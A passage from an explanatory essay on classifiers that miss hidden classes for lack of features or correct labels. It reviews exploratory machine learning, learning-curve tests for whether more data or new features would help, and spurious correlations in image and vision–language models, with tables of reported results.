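Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 handwritten digits, each described by six sets of measurements. They combined three numerals into one known class and three into another. Three more numerals formed the hidden class, and they randomly gave each of its examples one of the two known labels. The model started with one set of measurements and could acquire another, while the comparison model could not acquire any. Both models could decline to answer, which counted as predicting the hidden class.

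The table shows accuracy in per cent. The budgets are shares of the cost of measuring every candidate on all 600 training digits.

| Original measurements | No new features | 10% budget | 30% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological features | 57.5 | 71.1 | 87.0 |
| Fourier coefficients | 68.7 | 75.9 | 89.4 |
| Zernike moments | 73.8 | 76.2 | 86.3 |
| Karhunen–Loève coefficients | 86.9 | 85.9 | 88.2 |
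| Pixel averages | 92.2 | 90.6 | 91.8 |
| Profile correlations | 93.4 | 92.4 | 92.5 |

With the weakest measurements, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. With the strongest, it fell slightly, because those measurements could already separate the hidden class. The cascade kept such losses small. With the strongest measurements and a 10% budget, the new model alone was only 71.8% accurate because it had learned from few digits, but the cascade was 92.4% accurate.

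The figures are somewhat inflated because, according to the conference version, the researchers chose the value of θ that gave the best accuracy on the test data. They did this for both the comparison model and the model with the new feature, so the comparison is fairer than the individual percentages.

A second experiment used nine sensors worn on the body and hid the class "jogging" by labelling it "walking" or "running" at random. The method again did better than training without new features. It chose one of the two most useful extra sensors in every case but one. In that case, its choice allowed 91.8% accuracy, compared with the best possible 93.6%.

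### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the new model's expected cost can exceed the lowest possible with the best candidate feature. One part of this limit shrinks with the square root of the budget per candidate, so quadrupling the budget halves it, and doubling the number of candidates requires doubling the budget to keep it the same. The other part depends on how well the chosen type of model can fit the data, and no budget can remove it. The proof is for a budget divided equally among the candidates. Under some further conditions, dropping the worse half of the candidates each round makes the limit depend much less on the number of candidates.

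The method is guaranteed only to find the best of the candidate tests, so if none of them can detect cancer, the one it picks won't either.

It also measures errors against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. In the experiments, the hidden class had random labels, and the conflict between them could lead the model to decline to predict. Consistently wrong labels would not conflict. If staff always record cancer as asthma, adding a scan can help the model distinguish the cancer patients, but because they are all labelled "asthma", it can learn to give that diagnosis with even more confidence. A person would have to look at the scans and supply the missing label.

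More generally, both the 2020 and 2021 versions assume that confident predictions are safe, because the model's poor performance is the only sign of a hidden class. The conference version leaves confident errors caused by missing features to future work. As described in these versions, exploratory machine learning therefore deals with known unknowns, despite the paper's title. It would not examine patients with cancer whom the classifier confidently labelled "asthma". Zhao, Shan and colleagues (2024) published a later version under the same title in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

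### Which remedy fits

Developers who see a high error rate in one group need to know whether to pay for examples or for features. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error into three parts:

| Part | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Cases with the same features have different true labels | Measure new features |
| Bias | The model is too simple or too constrained to fit the group | Use a more flexible model |
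| Variance | The answer depends on which examples happened to be in the training data | Collect more examples |

"Bias" here is a statistical term and does not mean prejudice. If the same type of model is trained on many different samples of the same size, the main prediction for a given patient is the answer that most of these models give. Bias is present if the main prediction differs from the best possible answer, and variance is how often individual models differ from the main prediction.

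For example, if 70% of patients with a certain record have asthma, and 80% of the models predict "asthma" while 20% predict "not asthma", the expected error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38%. The best possible error is 30%, so variance adds 8 percentage points, which larger samples could remove. If most models predicted "not asthma" because they were too simple, larger samples would only increase the share that make this wrong prediction.

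Noise and bias are hard to measure because both are defined by comparison with the best possible classifier, which is normally unavailable (*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, 2023). Comparing two models is easier because noise is the same for both and cancels out.

A learning curve gives a more practical clue. It shows how a group's error changes with the number of training examples from that group, n, and usually has roughly the form

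error = αn^(−β) + δ.

The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the floor, which consists of noise and any remaining bias. Developers can estimate the curve by training on random subsets of different sizes from their existing data. In this invented example, both groups have an error rate of 20% with 1,000 examples, β is 0.5, and the floors are 5% and 18%.

| Examples from the group | Error, group A | Error, group B |
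|---|---|---|
| 250 | 35% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 4,000 (predicted) | 12.5% | 19% |
| 16,000 (predicted) | 8.8% | 18.5% |

Collecting 3,000 more examples would be worthwhile for group A but nearly useless for group B. For group B, developers could first try a more flexible model. If the error still levels off at the same point, missing features are the more likely cause.

This test has two weaknesses. Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate, because at practical sample sizes the part of the error that shrinks with more examples often dominates the curve. The curve also depends on the labels, which can be wrong. For the patients whose cancer was recorded as asthma, it would level off at an error of 30%, although the true error is 40%.

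### Three datasets, different remedies

Chen and colleagues applied their method to 32,561 census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records had reduced this kind of gap by 40%, but they estimated from a fitted curve that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The gap in false positives was 7.8 points (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women), and they estimated from the curve that it would be about 8 points however much data they added.

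New features might therefore help more. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men, so Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, since the existing features may explain men's salaries in these jobs better than women's.

They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. More training data reduced errors for every ethnic group, but the improvement appeared to be levelling off. Group size did not explain the differences in error, since Hispanic patients had the lowest error but made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for white patients. Among patients with cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups, so their notes would be a sensible place to look for missing information.

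A model that predicted book review ratings had a mean squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The results suggested that more reviews from the less represented gender could close this gap completely.

Chen and colleagues conclude that collecting more examples is often enough. That may be too optimistic, because it relies partly on extending curves beyond the data, and Tan and colleagues later found no reliable benefit from adding hospital patients from the affected group. None of these results distinguishes confident errors from other errors. The accuracy of Han and colleagues' image classifier levelled off at 0.85, but nobody can say whether noise or bias set that limit without comparing other models or features.

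### When more data strengthens a misleading cue

Extra data can also make a group's errors worse. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied two sets of photographs with misleading cues. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model had to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among the women than the men. In Waterbirds, it had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appeared against water. The researchers measured the error in the group on which the model did worst, such as blond men or waterbirds on land.

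Even though training gave small groups extra weight, larger networks made fewer errors on average but more on those groups. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training example exceeded 60%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how many examples a model has to memorise. Suppose that in a set of 3,000 bird photographs, the background matches the bird in 90%, but the bird's shape is clear enough to identify it in only 80%. A network that relies on the background must memorise 300 exceptions, compared with 600 for one that relies on shape. If large networks tend towards solutions that require less memorising, they will use the background.

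| Training photographs | To memorise if using background | To memorise if using shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 typical, 300 exceptions | 300 | 600 |
| 12,700 typical, 300 exceptions | 300 | 2,600 |
| 27,000 typical, 3,000 exceptions | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 300 typical, 300 exceptions | 300 | 120 |

Adding 10,000 typical photographs gives a model more reason to rely on the background. Ten times as much data in the same mixture leaves the balance between background and shape unchanged. Only the balanced set, which is by far the smallest, gives the model more reason to rely on shape.

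Discarding data reduced the worst-group error in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. They cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the photographs. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best model trained on all the data, and about the same average error. Giving smaller groups extra weight did not have this effect in large networks, because once a network fits every example, including the exceptions, changing the weights of the examples no longer changes what it learns.

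The study doesn't show that more data is harmful in itself, because it varied the size of the network and the balance of the groups, not just the amount of data. In simulations with balanced groups, larger networks did better on the worst-performing group too.

More direct evidence comes from *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which found that adding images from a second hospital can make a model worse. Each hospital's images have their own artefacts. If a disease is more common at one hospital, that hospital's artefacts become a clue to the disease, as image width could have been for the retinal photographs. Models got worse even when the new hospital's images made the training data more similar to the test data. Balancing the data only sometimes solved the problem.

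Ordinary testing gives developers little reason to look for such cues. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that relying on a misleading cue can improve performance on data like the training data. A model that relies on the cue can therefore score higher on a test set from the same source.

### Evidence from larger models

In 2022, it was unclear whether training on web-scale data solves this problem. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that a CLIP model trained on 400 million image–text pairs was more sensitive to backgrounds than a model trained on 12 million, though the two models also differed in design. The CLIP model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), however, found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to be less vulnerable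 to misleading features, and that pretraining on larger datasets could help.

Later results partly support the more hopeful view of scale. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real members of a class from images that contained only a misleading cue. But the study still found over 220 failure cases by looking for internal features that contributed unusually strongly to confident predictions. Some involved ambiguous words, such as "crane", or writing inside the image, rather than misleading cues.

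Backgrounds do not explain every failure in an unusual setting. CLIP models are at least 5 percentage points less accurate on animals in uncommon surroundings than on animals in common ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that separating the animal from its background hardly changed this gap for some of the models. Adding photographs with different backgrounds might not close the gap for those models either.

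The most useful evidence on repair comes from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 124 kinds of misleading cue from questions about photographs that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because a person is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visible. All 15 vision–language models they tested, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. These scores overstate the models' weakness, because the researchers had chosen questions that one strong model got wrong and that exposed a cue in at least one of three models.

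They then trained two smaller models on some kinds of cue and tested them on others. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent.

| Further training | Questions with unseen kinds of cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| One real question per kind of cue | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Ten synthetic questions per kind of cue | 78.4 | 67.2 |
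| Synthetic and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on ordinary examples did not help this model, but training on varied examples of misleading cues helped it handle cues it had not trained on. Retraining can therefore reduce errors beyond the specific ones people have found. However, the largest gain came with a 14-point drop on ordinary questions. The model may have learned partly to distrust the obvious answer, which helps on trick questions but hurts on others. Each round of testing also covered only about 25 kinds of cue.

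Developers may be able to rebalance the data without knowing the cue. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, makes the same fixed change to every training input and records which predictions flip. Examples that the network memorised individually flip far more often than those it classifies by a shared rule, so the flips identify the exceptions. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group was 57.3% without rebalancing, 80.8% with rebalancing based on these examples, and 85.8% with rebalancing based on the true groups. The method only works if the training data contain exceptions. The cat-and-dog data from Lakkaraju and colleagues had none, because every training dog was black and no training cat was.

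### Choosing something other than more examples

Most repairs cover only the concepts that somebody has found, and training on varied cues is only a partial exception. The Good–Turing estimate can suggest how much a dataset lacks, but it does not identify the missing concepts. Developers therefore need ways to limit the damage from errors they have not found or cannot fix.

New features and new labels work best together, and a small number can expose a hidden class. In the first group of patients, 10 of every 70 recorded as having asthma actually have lung cancer. If the health centre sent 20 randomly chosen patients with recorded asthma from this group for CT scans, and a specialist read the results, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one cancer. Unlike exploratory machine learning, this check does not depend on the classifier being unsure. A rarer disease would require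 many more scans.

Abstention suits cases where the features are inadequate and the classifier's confidence reflects this, such as a diagnosis made with a confidence of 0.60. It takes staff time, and it fails where consistent labelling errors have pushed the confidence towards 1. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs would not help there either, because these patients' records closely resemble the training data.

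People can restrict the classifier's use without a warning from the classifier, but they need to know roughly where the features or labels are inadequate, even if they cannot tell which individual predictions are wrong. For example, the health centre could use the classifier only for patients young enough that lung cancer is very unlikely, and refer older patients to a hospital with a scanner.
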